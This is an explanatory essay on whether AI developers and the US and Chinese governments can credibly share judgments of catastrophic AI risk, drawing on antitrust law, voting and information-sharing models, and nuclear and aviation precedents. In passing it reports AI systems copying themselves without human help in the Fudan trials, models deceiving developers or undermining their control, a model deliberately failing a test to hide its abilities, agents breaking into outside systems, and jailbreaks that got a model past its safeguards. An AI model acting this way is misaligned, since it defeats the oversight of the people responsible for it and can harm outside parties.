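Some evidence is dangerous in itself. In December 2011 a US advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out key details of two studies in which researchers had made bird flu spread between ferrets through the air. The board wanted to keep the details from terrorists, but leaving them out would have made it harder for other scientists to judge the danger. The board supported publication the following March, after reading revised versions. An AI company whose model had designed a pathogen could give rivals its estimate of the risk, but it could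 not safely share the design.

Companies also fear leaks. The memo that Ilya Sutskever sent as a disappearing email became a court exhibit. If Anthropic told OpenAI in confidence that it put the chance of catastrophe at 15%, and the figure leaked, investors' lawyers would ask why Anthropic had left it out of its prospectus.

Competition law is the obstacle companies talk about most. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, employees of some leading developers often give their lawyers' antitrust concerns as a central reason for not cooperating more. One area affected is distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the answers of another developer's model. American companies accuse Chinese developers of distilling their models on an industrial scale. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit, testified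 that its members had been cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it at all.

### What competition law permits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, automatically and weigh the effects of others under a "rule of reason". Exchanging information can also be illegal. The American Action Forum gives the example of Agri Stats, which collected and distributed data on the meat industry. The Justice Department alleged that this helped meat producers raise prices and reduce output, and the two sides have since settled.

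Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* points out that an agreement to slow AI development looks like an agreement to reduce output. Safety may not be much of a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from badly designed buildings.

Telling a rival "we think our next model has a 10% chance of escaping our control" carries much less antitrust risk than agreeing to delay the model. But the estimate is most useful when the company also explains what the model can do and when it plans to release it. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* treats sharing capabilities and release dates as legally riskier than sharing reports of flaws or attacks. If both companies slowed down soon after exchanging estimates, a plaintiff could also present the exchange as the start of an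 agreement.

Companies now have less official guidance. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024. They had already withdrawn health-care policies in which they promised not to challenge certain exchanges of information, according to DLA Piper (2026). In February 2026 they asked for comments on new guidance.

Officials have been more open to cooperation on safety than to an antitrust exemption. In September, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the companies wanted protection from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered a meeting to any AI company with a concern. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though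 several would welcome guidance.

Guidance wouldn't stop private lawsuits. On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow down. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements and don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. They treat Dario Amodei's essay as an offer and cite his remark that some safety conversations would need a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. Whatever the court decides, a cautious lawyer who reads the complaint will probably advise executives to say less to one another.

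The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a bill that Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in the U.S. Senate in July 2026, would give companies much more protection. It would let them exchange information in good faith about risks listed in the bill, including AI that people can no longer control. An honest estimate of that risk would probably qualify. Companies could also agree to delay development or release if they first notified the Justice Department in writing.

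A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove that reducing risk was its "exclusive purpose", with any other purpose accounting for at most an insubstantial part of its action. That would be difficult for the company in the earlier example, which stood to gain $2 billion commercially from a rival's slowdown. A judge would have to distinguish the company's concern about risk from its commercial motive, as its rival must. The bill would protect the notices from public-records requests, but it would not similarly protect what companies tell one another, so a court could still order them to produce their estimates.

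Bloomberg's unnamed source said in September that lawmakers had folded the proposal into the annual defence bill, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. An American exemption wouldn't bind European regulators, who can act against some exchanges of information without proving a formal agreement. (Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) explains this rule in connection with pricing software.)

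Companies that would rather not talk can also use fear of antitrust law as an excuse. Just Security's article, written by people who advised on the bill, acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may limit cooperation too. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company needed no waiver to work on safety with Anthropic and Google, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*.

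### When competitors tell each other the truth

Companies that are legally allowed to share their risk judgments may still misreport them. Economists who studied information sharing between competitors used to assume that firms that agreed to share information would report it truthfully. Amir Ziv dropped that assumption in *Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (1993).

Suppose two firms sell the same product at a price of 100 minus their total output. One firm's cost is either 10 or 40 a unit, and only that firm knows which. Its rival's cost is 25 a unit, which both firms know. If the first firm persuades the rival that its cost is 10, the rival expects strong competition and makes 20 units, compared with 30 if it believes the cost is 40.

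| Firm's true cost | Profit if the rival believes 10 | Profit if the rival believes 40 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1,225 | 900 |
| 40 | 400 | 225 |

If a company wants its rival to believe the same risk estimate whatever the truth is, the rival has no reason to believe a report it can't verify. A contract to exchange reports doesn't help if nobody can check them. Warnings between AI companies have the same weakness, though a company has some reason to avoid false alarms, because they might lead its competitor to ignore a real warning later, and both could suffer.

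Jeremy Stein found a more hopeful case in *Conversations among Competitors* (2008). In his model, two competitors take turns developing an idea, and each can make the next improvement only if the other has passed on the last one. Suppose a company loses 3 in advantage by telling a rival about an idea, but would gain 10 from an improvement in return. If the rival has a 50% chance of finding an improvement and sending it back, the company's expected gain is 5, which exceeds the loss, so it should share. If the chance is 20%, the expected gain is only 2, so it should keep quiet. A company doesn't benefit from lying while the conversation continues, because its rival can't improve on a false idea.

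Companies that exchange methods for tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards fit Stein's model of conversation between competitors, because one company's discovery helps another find the next. A rival can't build on a bare risk estimate of 15%. The companies would do better to exchange the tests and arguments behind their estimates, as long as each still expects to learn something. Stein's model also predicts that competitors will keep their most valuable ideas within small groups. Those ideas may include the best evidence of danger, because a result that shows how a model could improve itself would also help a rival build such a model.

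### Pooling five sealed estimates

An intermediary such as METR could collect a sealed estimate from each company and publish only a combined figure. Suppose five companies put the chance of a defined catastrophe at 2%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 30%. Their mean is 12.4% and their median, the middle estimate, is 10%. If the company at 30% reports 100% instead, the mean rises to 26.4% but the median stays at 10%.

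Hervé Moulin showed in *On Strategy-Proofness and Single Peakedness* (1980) that when a group adopts the median report, no participant can gain by lying if each has a favourite result and likes other results less the further they are from it in either direction. If three companies estimate the risk at 2%, 10% and 30%, and each wants the group to adopt its own estimate, the median is 10%. The company at 30% can't raise it, because any report above 10% leaves the median where it is and any report below 10% lowers it. The company at 2% can't gain by lying either, and the one at 10% already has the result it wants.

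The group could also make the rule more cautious by adding fixed votes to the real ones. Moulin showed that each company still does best by voting honestly. With three extra votes of 100% and one of 0%, the middle of the nine numbers is 15%, however much the company at 30% exaggerates.

But Moulin's result is about the figure each company wants the group to adopt, which may not be the figure it believes. A company that believes the risk is 5% but wants its rivals as frightened as possible has a favourite result of 100%, and it does best to report that. The median limits the damage only while such companies are in a minority:

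| Companies that report 100% | Mean | Median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 12.4% | 10% |
| The one at 30% | 26.4% | 10% |
| Those at 5% and 30% | 45.4% | 15% |
| Those at 5%, 15% and 30% | 62.4% | 100% |

The median also doesn't depend on how good each company's evidence is. If the company at 30% had found a danger that the others hadn't tested for, the group would be wrong to settle on 10%.

### Voting against one's own evidence

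Companies with identical goals may still misreport their findings if the voting rule is wrong, as David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks showed in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (1996). A vote changes the outcome only when the other votes leave the count one short of the threshold, so a sensible voter considers what the others must have seen to vote that way, and may then vote against its own evidence.

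Suppose five companies each run a separate test on the same kind of AI system. Before testing, the system is as likely to be dangerous as safe, and each test gives the right answer 70% of the time. All five want to stop if the chance of danger is above 20%.

| Alarming results out of five | Chance that the system is dangerous |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 7% |
| 2 | 30% |
| 3 | 70% |
| 4 | 93% |
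| 5 | 99% |

They should therefore stop if at least two tests are alarming. Suppose stopping takes three votes, and a company with a reassuring result expects the others to vote according to their tests. Its vote matters only if exactly two of the others vote to stop. In that case there are two alarming results and the danger is 30%, so it should vote to stop despite its own reassuring result.

If a single vote is enough to stop, a company with an alarming result has the opposite problem. Its vote matters only if the other four have all seen reassuring results, in which case the danger is just 7%, so it should vote to continue. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer studied the same problem for juries in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998). When a conviction must be unanimous, a juror who thinks the defendant is innocent may still vote guilty, because that vote matters only if all the others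 vote guilty, which suggests they saw evidence of guilt. Requiring unanimity can therefore lead juries to convict more innocent people than a majority rule would, even though it seems to protect them.

If two votes are enough to stop, each company in the example should vote honestly. But the group could choose that rule only if it knew how reliable the tests were and how much danger its members would accept. The group could more simply collect the test results themselves and calculate the risk from them, though companies that wanted different outcomes might still withhold results or share only those that suited them.

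### What the companies share now

The main channel for confidential exchange is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceXAI and smaller developers don't belong to it. In March 2025 the members signed an agreement on sharing information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* divides into three categories:

- vulnerabilities, such as ways of getting round a model's safeguards
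- threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model
- "capabilities of concern", which could cause large-scale harm to society

The last category is the closest to a risk judgment. It includes information about a model's ability to help with weapons or hacking, or to act on its own. But knowing that a rival's model can help make a weapon is different from knowing how likely the rival thinks a catastrophe is.

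According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, members have shared security flaws, collections of successful attacks on safeguards, and improved safety protocols. Bloomberg, as cited by the International Center for Law & Economics, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also sharing information about distillation through the Forum in April 2026, but were still unsure what they could lawfully exchange. Members have not published any catastrophic-risk estimates from these exchanges. The text of the agreement isn't public, as the online comment *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out, so members might share some estimates privately, but the Forum's own descriptions don't mention any.

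In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. They relaxed some safeguards for the tests and published their findings that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's general-purpose models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to help with simulated misuse, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved as well as Claude or better in many tests. OpenAI found that Claude often refused to answer factual questions when it was unsure.

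Each company learned this without having to trust the other's description of its models, which is a big advantage over exchanging reports. However, the tests measured how models behaved and didn't cover either company's view of the chance of catastrophe. They also covered models the public could already use, so they revealed little about the more advanced systems rivals would worry about most.

OpenAI's talks with Anthropic and Google began after Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body in July 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*. The companies have said the talks are about standards and safety, but haven't said that they compared risk estimates. Earlier that year, METR pooled private evidence in a joint assessment of four companies, but it gave them its own view of the danger, not one another's.

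### What nuclear operators and airlines do

American nuclear operators share judgments of one another's safety. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, and every operator joined. Its inspection teams, which include staff from other operators, visit and rate each plant about every two years. The ratings stay confidential within the industry. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees describes how INPO showed them to a room full of chief executives, so that the head of a badly run plant had to face his peers.

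Peer pressure wasn't always enough without a regulator that could close a plant. INPO privately criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the owner's board, and the company's top executives soon left.

Aviation's best-known reporting system collects facts about near misses. In December 1974, a TWA jet hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. United had warned its own pilots after one of its crews narrowly avoided the same mistake six weeks earlier, but the warning hadn't reached TWA's pilots. The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 to spread such warnings. Pilots and others send reports to NASA, which removes their names and passes on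 the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for accidental violations if the person reports them within ten days. Lehane cited airlines as a precedent for AI companies' cooperation on safety.

AI companies lack several of the conditions that make these systems work:

| Condition | Nuclear power and aviation | AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who takes part | Every American nuclear operator, and pilots from any airline | Six companies in the Forum |
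| Competition | Most nuclear operators served separate areas, and airlines rarely compete on safety | Companies compete on the capabilities that create the danger |
| Regulator | Can close a plant or ground an aircraft, and waives some penalties for reporting | No comparable regulator in the United States |
| Feedback | Frequent faults and near misses | Few serious incidents and no catastrophe |

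AI companies could copy some of these conditions fairly easily. Senator Mark Warner proposed a voluntary incident-reporting system in July 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Competition is harder to remove, because an AI company that learns how a rival tests its best model may also learn how to build a better model. A nuclear operator that learned how a plant in another state had fixed its pumps didn't take that plant's customers.

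INPO sends inspectors, and the aviation system collects accounts of particular events, so neither industry relies on operators' opinions of how dangerous their own work is. For AI, an intermediary could combine inspections like INPO's with sealed estimates. It could also ask each company some questions whose answers will be known within a year, such as how likely it is that an AI agent at any member company will break into an outside system. After several rounds, rivals would know which companies tended to overstate risks and which tended to understate them. A company could still build a reputation by answering the short-term questions honestly and then lie about the risk of catastrophe, so rivals should also check whether its inspection results fit its estimate.

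## What American and Chinese developers know of each other's views

No Chinese company belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, so American and Chinese developers have to learn about each other's views mainly from publications, intermediaries and governments. Chinese developers have far more to read, because American companies publish system cards and risk reports, and their chief executives write long essays about catastrophe. Chinese developers have published less about extreme risks, but more than their reputation for silence suggests.

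### What Chinese developers have said and published

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (called Z.ai abroad), signed the 人工智能安全承诺, a set of safety commitments drafted by an industry alliance linked to a government research academy. The companies promised to create safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses, protect data and infrastructure, disclose more about their models and support research on the safety of advanced AI. They didn't name any capability at which they would stop, so signing revealed little about a company's risk judgment. In 2025 the alliance added wording on frontier risks and international cooperation.

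Zhipu had already promised more in May 2024, when it was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Signatories agreed to define what level of risk would be intolerable, to publish a safety framework by February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. In December 2025 METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks, none of them Chinese.

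The closest Chinese equivalent is the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, published in July 2025 by the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. It covers seven dangers, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception by models, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research. Each has a yellow line, an early warning beyond which a developer should strengthen its safeguards and restrict deployment. Each also has a red line marking intolerable risk, beyond which the developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

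The laboratory then tested Chinese and American models against these lines. It found that no model had crossed a red line, but most had crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, and it couldn't rule out that most had also crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. An update in February 2026 examined five of the seven areas in more detail. This work shows fairly clearly how the laboratory judges the risks, and gives its evidence. But the framework doesn't bind DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu or Moonshot, so an American company can't infer from it what those four believe or would do.

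The companies' own tests mostly concern harmful requests. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, DeepSeek rated the built-in safety of its model R1 as moderate, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o. It acknowledged that users could trick R1 into giving plans for making explosives, and that people could retrain a public model to remove its protections. R1 had already been available for anyone to download for eight months. Moonshot compared how well its model Kimi K2 and models from DeepSeek and Alibaba resisted several methods of attack. Alibaba released filters that detect harmful requests and answers. Such work shows how reliably a model refuses to help, but not how much damage it could do or whether it could escape its developer's control.

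Individuals have said a little more. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told a company conference that the ultimate goal was a self-improving superintelligence that surpasses humans. Two months later the DeepSeek researcher Chen Deli said he was positive about the technology but negative about its likely effect on society, because AI might take over most human work within 10 to 20 years. Neither remark included a probability of catastrophe, and Chen's concern was about jobs rather than human survival.

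In its December 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute gave Zhipu and DeepSeek each a D overall and Alibaba's cloud division a D−. Meta and xAI also got a D, so nationality alone doesn't explain the low grades. The Institute had cautioned in July 2025 that its index rewards self-governance and information sharing, which are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and that China relies more on regulation.

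The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in September 2025 that a version of R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. That is good evidence about R1's safeguards. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the report to boast that American AI dominated, so a Chinese developer had some reason to see it as advertising.

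### How to interpret a quiet company

A company that publishes nothing about catastrophe may not be worried, or it may consider the subject a matter for the state. Before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, a company generally has to pass a security assessment and file the model with the internet regulator. The regulator's 2024 technical standard listed 31 risks to test for, but most concerned forbidden content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and people's legal rights. A company could satisfy the regulator without forming a view on loss of control, or form one and see no reason to tell the public.

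Other companies may have tested for extreme risks even though they don't usually publish the results. The *South China Morning Post* reported in September 2025, citing an unnamed source, that DeepSeek had privately evaluated its models' ability to copy themselves and to carry out cyberattacks. If the report is right, an American would be wrong to conclude from DeepSeek's silence that it had never tested for these risks. The source didn't reveal what DeepSeek found.

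A company's silence is stronger evidence that it isn't worried when worried companies usually publish. Suppose half of all developers are worried, and in one country 80% of the worried ones and 20% of the others publish tests for catastrophic risks. Silence then lowers the chance that a company is worried from 50% to 20%. If only 15% of worried companies and 5% of the others publish in another country, silence lowers the chance only to 47%. Publishing still raises it to 75% there, compared with 80% in the first country. For Americans, silence from most Chinese companies is therefore weak evidence about whether they are worried, but a test that one of them publishes voluntarily is much stronger evidence.

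A developer's decision to release a powerful model for anyone to download is very little evidence of what it would do with a much stronger one. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu have all released such models, and an American who fears misuse may conclude that they see little danger, especially since a release can't be undone. But the developer may think that a particular model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, and open release also helps a company with fewer chips and less name recognition win users abroad.

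### When a government can direct the company

In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips. A government that can decide which chips a company buys can probably also stop it from training a model, or press it to go faster. A month earlier, China's cabinet had set a target of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027.

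The beliefs of senior officials therefore matter more than those of Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, in predicting whether China's developers would join a slowdown. If there were a 30% chance that Beijing would permit a pause, an American who was certain that Liang wanted one should still put the chance of a pause at no more than 30%. If Beijing ordered a pause, Liang's doubts about it would hardly matter. But DeepSeek's staff know more than officials do about what its models can do, so officials who want an accurate estimate of the danger depend on what the company tells them.

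Chinese officials' published views are more explicit than the companies'. In 2024 a national standards committee, working under the internet regulator's guidance, published an AI safety framework warning that future systems might gather resources, copy themselves and try to take control from people. A second version in 2025 gave loss of control more prominence. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reported that the foreign minister, Wang Yi, said on 23 October 2026 that China and America had a responsibility to keep AI's development under human control. Such statements are easy to make, and the same government wants AI used throughout the economy. It could sincerely want both human control and widespread use if it thinks regulators can manage the danger.

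A Chinese observer could believe everything in Dario Amodei's essays and still doubt that America would accept a limit on AI. American executives talk about slowing down, but no American law obliges their government to agree. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He also called the technology "almost completely good", though he said people had to watch it.

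### What researchers on both sides agree about

Scientists have found it easier to agree than companies or governments. Since 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together senior Chinese and Western researchers, including Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, including copying itself without human approval, seeking power, helping to build weapons of mass destruction and deceiving its developers. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the proposal. In Shanghai in July 2025, another group stated that some systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' control, and asked governments for red lines that others could verify.

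This is decent evidence that concern about loss of control isn't only American. But the organisers chose whom to invite, and people who think the subject is fantasy are unlikely to help draft a statement about it. Zhang's signature is more informative because, unlike most signatories, he runs a company, though he gave up little by signing, and his company still hadn't published the framework it promised in Seoul two months later.

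Chinese laboratories have also done original research on the danger. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University reported that systems built on two downloadable models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, could create a working copy of themselves without human help. Meta's succeeded in 50% of trials and Alibaba's in 90%. In a later paper, 11 of 32 systems did so. The researchers concluded that AI had already crossed a red line. Shanghai AI Laboratory also tested self-replication but found no model beyond its red line. The findings differ partly because Fudan's systems were told to copy themselves on a computer already set up for them, while the laboratory's framework also considers where a model runs and what threat it faces there. The two Chinese groups therefore disagree about whether there was cause for alarm, as American groups often do.

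Surveys of researchers are less helpful. In a 2016 survey, people who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when machines would outperform humans at every task. The median answer was 28 years among those with undergraduate degrees from China and 76 years among those with undergraduate degrees from the United States. This suggests that Chinese researchers didn't dismiss advanced AI as a distant prospect, but it doesn't show whether they expected it to be dangerous, and ten years of progress have made all the answers obsolete. In a 2023 Chinese online poll, whose participants weren't all researchers, only about a quarter supported a six-month pause on training the most powerful models, while about nine in ten wanted safety and ethics rules for large models in public use.

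A better survey would ask staff at DeepSeek, Alibaba, OpenAI and Anthropic the same anonymous questions and define the catastrophe and the time span in both languages. If the answers differed no more between countries than between companies in the same country, developers would have little reason to infer a rival's risk judgment from its nationality.

### How American warnings sound in China

Many people in China have heard American warnings about AI alongside American efforts to keep China from building it. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and in July 2025 the White House called its AI strategy *Winning the Race*. In Davos, Amodei suggested that he and Demis Hassabis could agree on a slower pace once America stopped selling China those chips. His September plan leaves authoritarian countries until last. Someone in Beijing can reasonably take these proposals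 as a plan to slow down after America has secured its lead.

Even an equal slowdown would appeal less to the side that is behind but catching up. Suppose American AI scores 100 in capability and improves by 10 points a year, while Chinese AI scores 90 and improves by 12. China catches up in five years. If both agree to halve their speed, it takes ten. A Chinese developer that was afraid of AI might accept this, but refusing wouldn't necessarily mean it was unafraid. It might think that the lead would give America power over China, and that a rival with that power would be dangerous too.

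Chinese officials object to being excluded more often than they dismiss the danger. On 16 November, a journalist asked the Foreign Ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, about an AI supply-chain agreement between America and nine other countries. She replied that AI was humanity's common wealth and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed circles around it (Zeng 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). Days before the American and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen, Washington tightened its technology controls again, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. The Treasury was one of the agencies that helped draft the new controls, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Its head, Scott Bessent, also leads the American side of the AI dialogue.

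In October 2025 Yao Shunyu, a Chinese researcher who had moved from Anthropic to Google DeepMind, wrote that Anthropic's statements about China accounted for about 40% of his reasons for leaving. The company had called China an adversarial nation. He thought most of his former colleagues probably disagreed with that description.

American officials deny that they want to hold China down. On 1 December the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, said that America was "not pursuing the strangulation of China", but he still insisted on a favourable balance of power, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). There is also good evidence that American warnings about AI weren't invented to hold China back. Altman called superhuman AI a threat to humanity in 2015, eight years before DeepSeek existed, and American executives now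 warn about attacks by their own companies' agents. China has stronger grounds for suspecting the proposed remedies, because a person can sincerely fear AI and still choose the remedy that favours their own country.

Americans have a similar reason to doubt Chinese appeals for cooperation. Even if the Chinese government wanted only chips and more time, it would still call for shared benefits, universal rules and a central role for the United Nations, where many governments support it. It could also join talks on risk to make new export controls look hostile. American officials who see Chinese companies releasing strong models with weak safeguards may suspect that Beijing talks about human control of AI mainly for foreign audiences.

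Each side could test its suspicion by offering a remedy that gives it no advantage. America could propose limits that take effect only once Chinese developers have caught up to an agreed level. China could accept outside tests of its most capable models without asking for chips in return. Neither step would prove that a government fears a catastrophe, but a government interested only in its relative position would be unlikely to take it.

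### The dialogue announced in September 2026

American and Chinese officials met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, after then-President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). A commentary from Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising despite intensifying competition. In September, Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng held the dialogue's first session during trade talks, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry announcement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Xi then visited Washington, and both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents.

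Their announcements, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side, are nearly identical apart from the name and the date:

| | American description | Chinese description |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of "SI" | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
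| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For AI incidents |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for all artificial intelligence. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed to use it, but the Chinese statement did not say so. Researchers usually reserve the word for systems far more capable than people. A reader who didn't know how Trump uses it could think the two governments had jointly recognised the danger of such systems, when they had only agreed to discuss AI.

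American and Chinese officials also stressed different things. Bessent mentioned uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to groups outside government control, while the Chinese Foreign Ministry spoke of AI "for good and for all", according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The difference could reflect different fears, or only the different jobs of a treasury secretary and a diplomat.

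Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account run by the state broadcaster, gave a more detailed Chinese description of the agenda after speaking to people on the Chinese side of the talks. It reported that the November session was meant to deal with specifics. The two sides could begin by defining "major risk" and deciding which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control. They could then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what to share, and what happens to a side that doesn't comply. These are sensible questions that a government wouldn't need to answer if it wanted only a symbolic meeting between leaders.

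On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA noted that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement. China's state news agency reported more generally that Xi wanted AI to remain under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

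It is unclear whether the promised dialogue took place. On 24 November, legal scholar Gilad Abiri's Caixin article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month, so he evidently didn't count the leaders' meeting. He suggested that the dialogue next address what developers must do before releasing a system. Taiwan's United Daily News gave the date as 27 November in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. By 4 December, neither government appeared to have publicly confirmed that the session had happened. They may have met quietly, but China's Commerce Ministry announced the September session within days, so the lack of news is mild evidence that this one was delayed. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami later in December and could explain then.

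A missed date for talks would reveal little about either government's fear of AI, because the new chip controls, a busy month of summits or a dispute over the agenda could each explain it.

### Mutual notice of incidents as a signal

A duty to report incidents is the most developed of the measures under discussion. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the governments would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

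Suppose the two governments agreed to notify each other of AI incidents within three days. Each notice would expose a weakness and perhaps a new capability. In this made-up example, complying does 6 units of harm to each government, and an AI disaster would do 1,000. Hearing about the other side's incidents would reduce the chance of disaster by a tenth. The expected benefit of hearing about them is therefore 10 units for a worried government that puts the chance of disaster at 10%, but only 2 for an unworried one that puts it at 2%.

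| Reason for joining | Worried government | Unworried government |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only to prevent an AI disaster | 10 − 6 = +4 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| Also to avoid mistaken retaliation, worth 5 | 15 − 6 = +9 | 7 − 6 = +1 |

Joining an arrangement to give notice of AI incidents does not show that a government fears AI takeover, because a government that considered takeover absurd would still join to avoid a war. Besides helping to prevent a disaster, notice keeps one country from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, warned that neither government has a clear way to reassure the other after such an incident. Bessent has said that the dialogue is partly meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

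To reveal more about what governments believe, the agreement would have to cover failures that hurt nobody abroad, such as a model copying itself to another of the company's servers or deliberately failing a test to hide what it could do. A government that feared only retaliation would gain nothing by exchanging such reports, but one that feared loss of control would want them early, while the model was still confined to the company's servers.

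These reports would also be the easiest to withhold. If a government that hides an incident loses 10 when the other side finds out, reporting it is the better choice only if the chance of discovery is above 60%. The chance may well be that high for an attack that crosses the border, because the victim can investigate. Hugging Face, for example, disclosed July's attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. The chance is probably much lower for a failure inside a Chinese or American laboratory, unless inspectors can examine the company's records.

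Notices would therefore provide much of their information about conduct. A prompt, accurate notice would show that the company had detected the problem and told its government, and that the government had kept its word. It wouldn't show how likely the company's leaders thought a catastrophe was, especially if the law required them to report. A year without notices could mean that nothing went wrong, that nobody detected a problem, or that somebody kept quiet about one.

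The two countries could still begin by sharing reports of cross-border attacks, since they can check those reports. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. California might go first, because its law already requires developers to report serious incidents to the state. State senator Jerry McNerney told Yuyuan Tantian that California could build trust with China while the federal government moves more slowly.

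After a year or two, each government could compare the notices it had received with the incidents its own investigators had found. If every notice concerned an attack the victim had already detected, the exchange would show only that the other side was honest when it expected to be caught. If the other side also reported failures nobody else could have discovered, that would be much better evidence that it feared what its developers were building.
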